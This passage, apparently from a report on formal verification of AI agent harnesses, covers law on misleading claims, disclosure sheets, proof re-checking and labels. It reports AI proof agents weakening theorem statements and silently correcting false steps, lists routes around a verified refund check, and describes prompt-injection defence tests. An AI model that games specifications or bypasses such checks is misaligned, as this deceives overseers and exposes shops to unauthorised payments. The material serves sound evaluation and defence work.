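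The Commission similarly treats companies' sustainability reports as typically outside the consumer rules, because companies write them for investors, but the rules apply when a company reuses the information in consumer advertising. They would presumably also apply to an advertisement that quotes the title of a research paper about a harness, but not to the paper itself.

### California's SB 53

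The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a "frontier developer" from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its AI models, or about how it manages that risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The shop and the vendor have done neither, so the law does not cover them, no matter how much they exaggerate.

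The subject of the statement matters as well. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
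- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Suppose a frontier developer publishes the claim "our agent is formally verified safe". If the agent handles refunds and the announcement discusses only payments, the claim probably isn't about catastrophic risk. If the announcement adds that the verified harness prevents the model from escaping the developer's control, the claim clearly is about catastrophic risk, and it would be misleading if the agent also had a shell tool that bypassed the harness. Without such context, lawyers could argue either way about whether "safe" covers catastrophic risk.

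The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A harness is other software, but this exclusion would seldom help a developer whose harness failed. If a bug in the harness let a model carry out a cyberattack, the model would have materially contributed.

A second prohibition applies only to *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to recheck every proof about the harness before each release. If the build skipped some proofs, as Cryspen's did, and the developer still announced that it had followed its framework, the announcement would be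 false. A regulator would also have to consider whether the error was material.

#### Good faith and the penalty

Neither prohibition applies if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable given what was known at the time. A developer that relied on a machine-checked proof and overlooked an empty safety rule, like the one in the PocketFlow experiment, might well qualify. A developer whose engineers had warned the marketing department about the shell tool would have much more difficulty qualifying. The FTC's doctrine is stricter on this point, because an advertiser who sincerely believes a claim still needs evidence for it.

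The exception was a late change to the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state's Attorney General enforces the law. The new maximum equals what accessiBe paid over a plug-in that cost most customers $490 a year. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, it is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

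### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will soon impose nearly the same rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and most of the changes bring it into line with California's law.

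The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two prohibitions on false or misleading statements and the same good-faith exception. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't yet apply to claims developers publish in December 2026. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, although the prohibition on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones. Only the state can enforce the act against a misleading statement, because the act gives customers and competitors no right to sue.

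The act also creates a rule-making office within New York's financial regulator. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the act lists. It could therefore eventually ask for the assumptions behind a safety proof, but the act doesn't mention formal verification.

### One sentence, three speakers

Which laws apply to "our agent is formally verified safe" depends heavily on who publishes it and for whom:

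| Rule | Vendor's brochure for the shop | Shop's website for its customers | Frontier developer's product announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 and the substantiation doctrine (US) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Green Guides (US) | Analogy only | Analogy only | Analogy only |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general rule (EU) | Normally doesn't apply, but Directive 2006/114/EC does | Applies | Applies if it addresses consumers |
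| Directive 2024/825, whole-product ban (EU) | Analogy only | Analogy only | Analogy only |
| SB 53 (California) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or, for a large developer, its framework |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | As in California, for models with a link to New York |

For most companies that sell or use agents in the US, the FTC's doctrine is therefore the most important of these rules. It requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims but not to publish it. The FTC usually asks individual companies for their evidence in private and rarely announces an investigation before it is complete, so a buyer can't assume that anyone has checked a claim just because it has been on a website unchallenged for a year.

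## What to disclose about a proof and how to check it

US advertising law doesn't make vendors publish their evidence, so outsiders can check a proof only if the vendor volunteers the details. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants every discussion of formal verification to state precisely what people have proved and what they are trusting. Keles contrasts proofs with bug reports, which anyone can check by running the input and watching the program crash. A proof covers every possible input, and one wrong definition can invisibly make it worthless.

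A sheet with the nine fields below would give a checker most of what they need. The fields are in the order a checker would use them, so anyone who finds early on that the proof is about a different product can stop there.

| Field | What to publish | How an outsider tests it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component and version | Name, exact version, settings, type of processor | Look for the same version and settings in the installed product | The proof is about one function in an old release |
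| Exact theorem | The formal statement and every definition it uses | Work out by hand what it implies for a dozen cases | It allows a case that it should forbid |
| Plain-language property | One sentence for people who can't read the theorem | Ask someone who has seen only the sentence what it rules out | The sentence rules out something the theorem allows |
| Assumptions | Each condition, and who has to keep it true | Check each one in the deployment | A condition is false, or nobody can find out |
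| Trusted base | Unproved software and descriptions, with versions and sizes | Feed them random inputs and compare them with the real thing | Software that the proof relies on misbehaves |
| Skipped proofs and added axioms | The checker's own list | Run every proof again and print the list | An unexplained entry, or a module the build skips |
| Link to the deployed build | A fingerprint of the software and build instructions | Compute the fingerprint of the installed copy | The fingerprints differ |
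| Exclusions | Harms and routes that the proof doesn't cover | Try to cause the forbidden effect without the component | The effect happens |
| Date and re-checking rule | Date of the last full run, and what triggers a new one | Compare with the release history | The current release is newer than the last run |

### What the proof is about

The first field has to be specific because a name can stay the same while the proof behind it grows. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel's proofs, announced in August that seL4's security proofs were complete for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design. It had announced a proof that the code matches its specification in April 2024 and a proof of integrity, which shows that the kernel stops programs from altering data without authorisation, in April 2025. The new proof shows that the kernel also stops them from learning information without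 authorisation. The statement "seL4 is verified on ARM" would therefore have referred to a different body of evidence on each of those dates. Proofcraft's announcement fills several fields because it names the processor and the property and links to the assumptions.

A vendor should publish the formal text of the theorem, not just a paraphrase. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program, from launch to exit. The theorem is that every run that reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash during start-up, before `main`. Leip discloses this exception, but a plain-language field that read "this program never crashes" would be wrong.

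The online shop's entry for its daily refund cap might read:

> Theorem: for every sequence of refund requests in a day, the positive amounts that the harness approves add up to at most 2,000.
>
> In plain language, the harness never approves more than $2,000 of refunds in a day.

The shop can test whether the plain sentence matches the theorem by showing a colleague only the sentence and asking for ten situations it rules out. If the colleague suggests "two copies of the harness that approve $2,000 each", the shop must check whether the theorem covers two copies. If it doesn't, the sentence must say that it applies to a single copy.

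### Assumptions and the trusted base

An assumption is most useful when somebody can check it. Leip assumes, among other things, that the processor is a specific model, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, and that nothing from outside interferes with the process. A user can look up the processor in seconds, but checking for interference is harder because the user has to find out who else has administrator access to the machine.

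The shop can often turn a vague assumption into a request for a document. For example, to check the assumption that only the harness holds the payment key, the shop can ask the payment company for a list of active keys and the people who created them.

The trusted base also needs testing, because it can contain bugs that no proof would reveal. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, by feeding it huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on while they run. A buffer overflow is a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The proof about zlib was still valid. Tether's policy engine is also a Lean program, so the runtime and its version belong on Tether's sheet.

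### Running the proof again

An outsider with some technical skill can re-run a published proof without understanding it:

1. Use an isolated computer, because a proof project can run its author's code while the checker processes it. Install the exact version of the checker named on the sheet.
2. Delete any stored results and build everything, including modules that the vendor's settings skip. Cryspen's status file listed a module as verified although the standard build never checked its proof.
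3. Print the axioms behind the main theorem.
4. Compare the theorem that the computer has just checked with the one on the sheet.

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. In Lean, the command `#print axioms daily_cap` lists every axiom that the theorem `daily_cap` depends on. The equivalent in Rocq, another proof language, is `Print Assumptions`, and Dafny has an `audit` command. A normal Lean proof depends on at most three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`), which mathematicians accept. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap. Any other axiom needs an explanation. An axiom such as "approved refunds never exceed 2,000" would make the shop's theorem trivial, because it assumes the conclusion.

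Even a clean list omits the conditions written into the theorem itself, and it can't show that a definition is wrong.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in 2026 is a good model for this field. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, it has 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days. Nobody will read all of it, but Anthropic reported that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and has no gaps. Anthropic also compared the theorem with the statement already in Lean's mathematical library and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that it has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

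Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It takes a trusted copy of the theorem's statement and checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement with only the permitted axioms. The Fermat proof had the advantage that other people had stated the theorem in Lean long before Claude proved it. A harness proof lacks this advantage because nobody outside the shop has stated its refund policy in Lean.

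### Breaking the code on purpose

Re-running a proof confirms that the theorem follows, but the theorem may place few constraints on the code. A reviewer can test this by changing the code so that it misbehaves and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, the theorem doesn't rule out that misbehaviour.

As before, the shop's harness caps each refund a at 100 and the day's running total T at 2,000. Suppose one vendor proves "T never exceeds 2,000" and another proves "the positive amounts approved in a day add up to at most 2,000". These sound like the same guarantee. Here is what happens to each statement when someone sabotages the code:

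| Change to the code | "T never exceeds 2,000" | "Approved amounts add up to at most 2,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap to 2,500 | False | False |
| Delete the line that adds a to T | Still true | False |
| Allow negative refunds | Still true | False |
| Drop the limit of 100 per refund | Still true | Still true |
| Refuse every refund | Still true | Still true |

If nothing ever adds to T, it stays at zero and the harness can approve refunds without limit. The statement about T is still true, because it describes a variable in the program, not money.

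A change that survives doesn't always mean a mistake. Neither statement covers individual refunds or whether the shop pays customers what it owes them. Those properties need their own theorems or a line under exclusions.

Failures are harder to interpret, because a proof can break for trivial reasons such as a renamed variable. To be sure, a checker should look for a sequence of refunds that breaks the rule, or let an AI model try for an hour to repair the proof. If the model succeeds, the theorem still holds after the change.

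Fonseca and colleagues used this test when they disabled duplicate detection in IronFleet and the program still passed. Old bugs are also useful for this test because they really occurred, and Chaudhuri and colleagues include an exercise with historical bugs in their work on Signal. The vendor can publish its own list of changes, but outsiders should add a few, because a vendor is likely to pick changes it knows the proof will catch. The changes must also be made to the code, because in the PocketFlow experiment, tests that damaged only the proof did not detect the empty safety rule.

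### The software that is actually running

If the proof is about a compiled file, the vendor can publish the file's SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single byte gives a different code. The buyer can then compute the installed file's hash and check that it matches. If the proof is about source code, someone has to compile it following the published instructions and check that the result matches the product.

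The hash needs to cover the settings file as well as the program file, because a harness whose program file matches exactly can still have a cap of 20,000 in its settings.

When an AI model has translated the code into a proof language, no compiled file matches the proof. As a low-effort test, Tolmach and Klaus suggest turning the formal description into a program, running it and the real program on the same random inputs, and comparing the answers. Any difference shows that the description is wrong. Matching answers are evidence that it is right but don't prove it, because the random inputs may have missed a case where the two programs differ.

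A buyer can't compute the hash of a harness that runs on the vendor's servers. The best available substitute is a signed statement of which hash was in use on a given date, preferably from an auditor who has checked it.

The re-checking rule should name the events that require a new run. For the shop, these include any change to the harness or its settings and any new version of the checker or compiler. New tools for the agent don't affect the proof, but they require someone to review the assumptions again. Ideally, the build writes the version, axiom list, hash and date into the sheet, since people forget to update documents by hand.

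### Trying to get around the component

An evaluator can run a simple test for bypasses without reading a proof. The evaluator makes a test copy of the agent with the same tools, passwords and network access as the real one, but connects it to a dummy payment account and sets the verified check to refuse every refund. The evaluator then asks the agent, some staff and an AI model acting as an attacker to get money out of the account. Any payment that goes through has bypassed the check.

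The test should include routes that have worked elsewhere, such as a shell command, a browser with a saved login, a shortened web address and a second key someone created for an emergency. The shop also has to check that the test copy matches the live system, because an administrator may have since given the live agent an extra login.

Once the agent is in use, the shop can compare the payment company's records with the harness's log every day. A payment with no matching approval is a bypass. This comparison catches routes that nobody thought to test, but only after the payment has gone through.

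A week of failed attempts doesn't establish complete mediation, and how strong the evidence is depends on how hard people tried. The sheet should therefore report who ran the test, for how long and with which models, because a stronger attacker next year may find a route that this year's attackers missed.

### Why people have to read what an AI specified

AI models now write many specifications as well as the proofs. The checker catches mistakes in the proof, but it cannot determine whether the specification matches what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, since weaker statements are easier to prove.

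#### Descriptions of software

In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave AI models the source code of eleven real systems and asked for formal descriptions in TLA+. They checked whether each description had valid syntax, ran, conformed to the code, and had the properties the system should have. To check conformance, they added logging to the real program and tested whether the description allowed the recorded behaviour.

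SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports the team's later run on newer models. As mentioned earlier, the models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on conformance. They averaged 41% on the expected properties. Simple locks caused little trouble, but on complicated systems that span several servers, the descriptions that ran at all scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and the expected properties.

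One mistake was in Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. When a real server receives a message from a later election round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. The description let a server process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own, so it left out states that occur in every election.

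For a safety proof, leaving states out is worse than adding extra ones. A rule that holds throughout the description also holds for the program, as long as the description includes everything the program can do. But the proof doesn't cover any real behaviour that the description omits. For example, an AI model might describe the shop's harness as checking the total and paying in one step, when the real code waits for the bank in between. The proof would then miss the case in which two refunds get past the check during the wait.

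The 46% is for models that were only asked for a description. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code, which can explore the code themselves, are already strong at this work. Specula, an agent built by the same team, gets full marks for conformance and properties on all the current tasks. That is a very large improvement, but the recordings cover only what the program did while someone was logging it.

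#### Translations of mathematics

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 400 graduate-level statements from mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed. Only 60.5% were also faithful, meaning that two AI judges each gave the translation at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the original's meaning.

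Some of the missing 29 points could be due to judging errors. For a revised version with 227 statements, people reviewed all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were translation errors.

The agent in that study used GPT-5.2, and newer models are much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, and the remaining judge approved 83.3% of the statements for each. AI models reviewed the 54 rejections, classed only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the others to errors by the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge approved, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training because they are public, but 60.5% is still no longer a fair estimate of what the best models can do.

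One of the agent's errors shows how subtle translation errors can be. The textbook statement is that any nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none, so in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. The translation is therefore false, even though it looks like a word-for-word copy of the textbook. Three human experts gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so a vendor shouldn't rely on a single reader either.

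#### Silent corrections

The false step described earlier, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", comes from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), which requires the translation of an invalid step to be false as well. One way to confirm that a translation is false is to find values that make the "if" part true and the conclusion false. If x is a real number, such a value exists, because some x satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and 3ˣ⁺² is then 45. But the translating model had made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so there is no counterexample. Tolmach and Klaus report that every specially trained translator in the study silently corrected false steps in this way, and that the translators best at translating correct statements did so most.

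*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that helps students write proofs. Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system kept revising it until Lean accepted a version without the mistake.

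This habit is dangerous when the code being translated has a bug. Suppose the shop's code approves refunds up to $1,000 because someone typed an extra zero, while the comment above it gives the limit as $100. An AI model that writes 100 in the formal description has corrected the bug there but not in the code. The proof succeeds even though the shop still approves refunds of $1,000.

#### How to review a specification

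The specification's reviewers should include someone who knows the refund policy, even if that person can't read Lean. Before seeing the specification, they write down cases with known answers: approve $100, refuse $101, refuse −$500, refuse £100. An engineer then works out what the specification gives for each. They also find a realistic situation that makes each "if" in the theorem true, and a run that puts something in each list. These checks would catch the natural number in the false step and the empty list in PocketFlow.

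The vendor should then freeze the statement before any AI starts on the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues do this. A person guides the agent that writes the specification, and their system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification.

AI models can help by suggesting awkward cases, and researchers are working on automatic checks of faithfulness. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) proposes one that needs no reference translation, but warns that uncritical use could spread subtle errors into formal libraries that people later treat as ground truth. Even a perfect translation of the shop manager's written policy would miss anything the manager wanted but didn't write down.

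### The sheet for Anthropic and Theorem's proofs

The proofs that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced on 22 October 2026 are a good test case for the sheet, although they don't concern a harness. They cover libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test feeds data into a library at an entry point and looks for an input that causes a crash. For each entry point, the proof shows that no input under 64 MB causes one.

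OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that a program converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs. This avoids much of the trouble with AI-written specifications, because the library's testers had already chosen what to test. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of Rocq, or about 33 per instruction.

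The middle column below draws mainly on the account in EconoTimes:

| Field | What Anthropic and Theorem have disclosed | What a user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Component and version | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V processors | Find the exact version of their own library |
| Exact theorem | Formal statements among the published materials | Read the one for their library |
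| Plain-language property | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Nothing, as this is clear |
| Assumptions | Input under 64 MB, one thread, a self-contained program, a fixed amount of memory | Compare with how they use the library |
| Trusted base | Rocq's kernel, the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, and other components, some newly published | Test the descriptions, or find someone who has |
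| Skipped proofs and added axioms | Published proofs that anyone can inspect | Run `Print Assumptions` on them |
| Link to the deployed build | Proofs about specific compiled programs | Establish whether theirs is one of them |
| Exclusions | No claim that the libraries have no other bugs, and a chapter on limitations | Check which functions the entry point reaches |
| Date and re-checking rule | Announced on 22 October 2026 | Ask for a new proof when the library changes |

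The announcement does best on the property, the assumptions and the exclusions. That deserves credit, because these are the fields companies most often leave vague.

For most people, the link to the deployed build is the weakest field. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a version of the standard C library. The proofs are about RISC-V programs that use musl, a simpler version. Leip, whose firm is working on x86 proofs and so has an interest in the difference, gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version takes 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the hand-optimised glibc version for Leip's processor takes 316, so a proof about the musl code doesn't establish anything about the glibc code.

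An x86 user still benefits, because most bugs in a library's source code affect every processor. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. But the user can't truthfully claim that the installed copy has been proved free of crashes.

The repairs also complicate the version field. Where Claude had to fix a library before proving anything about it, the proof applies to the repaired version and doesn't cover the code of anyone who hasn't installed the fix. According to EconoTimes, the published materials include proofs for the targets that needed no changes and specifications for those that Claude couldn't prove. Listing the failures is unusually helpful because users can check whether a particular target has no proof. DeepMind's proofs about Signal, by contrast, are all about unmodified code,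 so users don't need a repaired version for the proofs to apply.

### Confidential code and the cost of checking

A vendor that keeps its code secret can still fill in most of the sheet. The plain-language property, assumptions, exclusions, hash and date reveal little about how a program works, and a theorem about refunds can mention requests and approvals without describing the steps between them. The re-run, the axiom list and the sabotage test do need the code, but an auditor can do them under a confidentiality agreement and sign the results together with the hash of the files. The sheet should name the auditor, because the buyer has to trust them. If customers install the software themselves, they already have the compiled program, and the vendor can publish a proof about that program without the source code, though the proof will reveal a good deal about its design.

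The objection is stronger if the worry is that the sheet helps attackers, because "Only the harness holds the payment key" does suggest where to look. But a thief would look for the payment key anyway, whereas the shop's own staff might not realise that making a second one cancels the guarantee. The vendor can reasonably withhold the details of a specific flaw until a fix is available, as long as it doesn't claim the guarantee in the meantime.

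The time people need to check a proof is a more serious problem, because they have to read the trusted parts themselves even though computers can re-run the proofs. Assuming a rate of 200 lines an hour, which is probably optimistic for unfamiliar Lean, one careful reading of the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs takes 130 hours, longer than any shop will spend on checks before buying a customer-service agent.

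Much of this work needs doing only once. Leip points out that the checker and the processor description are the same for every program, so the effort spent on them is shared across all programs. One good public review of a processor description serves everyone who relies on it. The statements about a particular program are much shorter. The shop's daily cap, for example, fits on one line.

If the shop has only an afternoon, it should compare the hash and settings, read the theorem with the manager who wrote the refund policy, and run the bypass test. It can ask the vendor for the axiom list. None of this requires reading a proof. The bypass test covers the condition the vendor is least able to check, because only the shop knows what else it has connected to the agent.

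## How to word and label a verification claim

A nine-field sheet helps a reviewer, but most people see only a sentence based on it. That sentence has to be short enough for a brochure and still true when copied without the sheet.

### A sentence pattern

Two sentences can carry the essentials:

> We have proved that [component], version [number], [property], provided that [assumptions]. The proof does not cover [main exclusion].

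Suppose the vendor of the online shop's harness has proved the daily refund cap. It could write:

> We have proved that the refund check in our harness, version 2.3, never approves more than $2,000 of refunds in a day if the shop runs a single copy with the cap set to 2,000. The proof does not cover payments that bypass the check.

The order matters because people shorten sentences by cutting the end. If someone cuts the conditions here, they are left with "the refund check never approves more than $2,000 of refunds in a day", which is wrong only for a shop that runs a second copy or changes the cap. If the sentence had begun "The agent never pays out more than $2,000 a day", the shortened version would be wrong for any shop whose agent can also reach the staff payments page.

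When a company has checked the conditions and can make a claim about the whole agent, it should state those conditions first: "As long as only the harness holds the payment key, the agent cannot pay out more than $2,000 a day."

A sheet may list a dozen exclusions, but the pattern has room for only one. To choose it, the vendor can ask a customer who has read only the first sentence which checks they would now stop doing. If the shop's manager would stop comparing the bank's records with the harness's log, the main exclusion is payments that bypass the check.

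The claim should also describe the property in plain words. Moon and Varshney limit their guarantee to harms "expressible and exclusively mediated at the typed effect boundary", which is accurate, but few buyers would understand it. A plainer wording is that the guarantee covers harms that a rule on actions can describe and that can happen only through the verified loop.

### A headline, a paragraph and a label

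Here is the same proof at three lengths. The headline:

> Vendor proves daily refund limit in its agent harness

The paragraph:

> Version 2.3 of our harness checks every refund that the AI model requests through it. We have proved in Lean that this check never approves more than $2,000 in a day, whatever the model requests. This holds if you run one copy of the harness and leave the cap at 2,000. The proof does not cover payments made another way, such as through your staff payments page, or whether a customer deserves the refund. We last ran the proof on 1 December 2026. The full sheet lists everything else the proof relies on.

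The label:

> Refund limit: proved for harness 2.3, 1 December 2026
> Rest of the agent: not covered
> Full sheet: [link]

The headline can leave out the version because it reports that the vendor proved the limit, which stays true after the next release. A label stays on the product page and describes the current product, so it needs the version and the date. Without them, it becomes false if the vendor ships version 2.4 without rerunning the proof.

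Writers can catch accidental widening by checking that every noun and adjective in the short version also appears in the sheet's plain-language property. "Refund" and "limit" do. If the headline contains "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy" and the sheet doesn't, somebody added a claim while shortening.

### What the common words require

| Word | Evidence it needs | A sentence the vendor or shop could justify |
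|---|---|---|
| Verified | A machine-checked proof about the named part and version | "We have formally verified the refund check in version 2.3." |
| Tested | A described test, with the number of attempts and the result | "In 3,000 simulated conversations, our staff found no wrong refund." |
| Enforced | A running harness that blocks the action on every route the agent has | "The harness enforces the limit, and the agent has no other access to payments." |
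| Guaranteed | A proof, with its conditions in the same sentence | "While only the harness holds the payment key, we guarantee that the agent pays out at most $2,000 a day." |
| Safe | Evidence about every serious harm in a stated use | Probably none yet |

"Enforced" and "verified" are independent. A harness can enforce a rule that nobody has proved anything about, and a proved rule blocks nothing if the harness only logs decisions. Customers also know "guaranteed" as a promise to pay if something goes wrong, so a vendor that wouldn't cover the loss should write "proved" instead.

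"Verified" needs the most care because auditors use it for claims that don't involve a formal proof. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each AI agent that a bank deploys. The record is "Asserted" if the bank has only compiled its own documents and settings, "Validated" if the bank has also tested the agent, and "Verified" if a qualified outside assessor has run the tests. No level requires a proof. A vendor with a proof about its harness and a vendor with an outside audit could therefore both advertise something as "verified". Calling the first "formally verified" and the second "independently tested" makes the difference clear.

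The proposal also sets the strongest claim a bank may make at each level. For a Validated record, that claim is "No critical control failure under the conditions we tested", and the bank may not suggest that anyone independent was involved.

The word "safe" is hard to make precise in a verification claim. It is nearly always better to name the harm that has been ruled out, as in "the agent can't read files outside the project folder", because readers can then tell which harms the claim doesn't cover.

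### Why "verified agent" is the wrong name

When only the harness has a proof, calling the system a "verified agent" attributes the proof to the wrong part. The PocketFlow proof holds no matter what chooses the actions, so if it made an agent "verified", a random number generator in the same harness would also be a verified agent.

The label "agent with a formally verified refund limit" is long but correct. "Agent in a verified harness" is acceptable only if the proof covers the whole harness, which it rarely does.

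A company that has evidence about the agent as a whole should put it in a separate sentence. Hsu and colleagues offer a pattern for this, in which the company claims that the agent works reliably within four stated limits: how much it does without a person, the setting it works in, the kinds of action it may take, and the controls around it. Under this pattern, a harness proof would be evidence about one of the controls.

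### Four claims rewritten

| Place | Overclaim | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| News headline about PocketFlow | "Researchers prove AI agents safe, whatever the model" | "Researchers prove limits on files, tools and steps in a small agent framework" |
| Product badge | "Formally Verified Agent" | "Refund limit formally verified, harness 2.3. Rest of agent not covered." |
| Buyer's questionnaire: "Is your AI agent formally verified?" | "Yes." | "No. We have formally verified one part, the refund check in harness 2.3. We have tested the whole agent and attach the results." |
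| Sales page | "Blocks 100% of attacks" | "None of 360 test attacks caused a forbidden action. The harness refused about 180 attempts, and in the rest the model attempted nothing. All 20 ordinary tasks succeeded." |

The new headline is less exciting, but the word "safe" in the original was a mistake. The phrase "whatever the model" could stay if there were room, because the three limits hold for any model.

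A badge's position also affects what readers think it covers. Even the corrected wording could mislead if it appears in large type beside the agent's name, so the vendor should put it next to the refund settings. If there isn't room for the second sentence, having no badge is better. UL's two marks work in a small space because electricians can learn what each one means, but no such convention exists for AI agents.

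The questionnaire answer has to begin with "No" because the question was about the agent. The vendor may therefore score lower than a competitor who ticks "Yes". Buyers can prevent this by asking instead, "Which components have you formally verified, in which version, and for which property?"

### Assurance levels for agent skills

Skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task, are a good test of short labels because an agent may load many of them from strangers. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes four levels. Each one determines when the software running the agent must ask a person before an irreversible action such as sending an email or making a payment:

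- UNVERIFIED is the default. A person has to approve every irreversible action.
- DECLARED means that a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a declared list of capabilities. The runtime now approves the listed actions automatically and asks a person only about others.
- TESTED means that the skill has also passed a test under attack. The runtime behaves as before but checks its records during the session and stops if they don't add up.
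- FORMAL means that there is also a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its list. The runtime behaves exactly as it does for TESTED.

Metere uses levels because people who must approve everything soon approve without reading. Metere prefers four fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent could argue its way to a higher score, and because an auditor can check a single decision and revoke it.

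Trust rises most at DECLARED, rather than steadily as the names suggest. If a skill's list includes payments, the runtime stops prompting for those payments once a signer vouches for the skill, before anyone has tested or proved anything.

The test behind the "TESTED" label compares the changes that occurred in a set of files while AI agents with destructive instructions were at work with the irreversible actions that the runtime logged as approved and carried out. The skill passes if the two match, by operation and target, in every round. The label is easy to misread as "someone tested whether this skill does its job without causing harm".

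A skill could therefore delete every file and pass, as long as the log recorded each deletion as approved. In Metere's main experiment, the runtime approved every irreversible request, and the comparison correctly passed all 5,400 runs without an injected fault. It also caught the fault, such as a change missing from the log, in all 21,600 runs that had one. The comparison detects these kinds of fault by definition, so the perfect score mainly shows that the code implements the definition. Metere acknowledges that the comparison can't detect wrong content written to the right file, or an agent that reads a secret and passes it on through a hidden channel. It tests whether the gate worked, which concerns the runtime at least as much as the skill.

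The "FORMAL" label covers only one property, that a skill uses no kind of capability outside its list, and the evidence for that property varies in strength. The theorem about scripts requires an analyser that never misses an effect, but Metere reports that the default implementation searches scripts for text patterns. A search for `os.remove` would miss a script that imports the same function under another name.

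The default implementation also enumerates sequences of calls, which is practical only up to about eight calls, whereas Metere's worked example uses a solver to cover 100. So two skills marked FORMAL can rest on very different evidence. Each skill's files record which analyser ran, but a user who sees only the word "FORMAL" can't tell. A label such as "FORMAL: declared capabilities only, pattern scan, 8 calls" would be clumsier but much more informative.

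### Two defences with the same score

Test results need similar care. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two defences for an agent using a DeepSeek model. The first used a gate that required a confirmation recorded by the platform before any high-risk action, along with a check on details such as who may receive a payment. The second used a warning in the model's instructions and a keyword filter. Yin attacked each with 30 malicious scenarios in 12 variants. Both had an attack success rate of zero, meaning the agent never carried out the forbidden action.

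No attack succeeded under either defence. With the gate, the model attempted the malicious action in about half of the attacks, and the harness blocked it every time. With the warning and the filter, the model attempted it in 23% of attacks but mostly left out the details needed to carry it out, so that result depended on how one model reacted to one set of instructions. The warning and the filter also made the agent useless, since it completed none of the 20 ordinary tasks, compared with all 20 with the gate.

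Yin then ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacks on each:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 4.3% |
| Warning and keyword filter | 11 | 1.9% |
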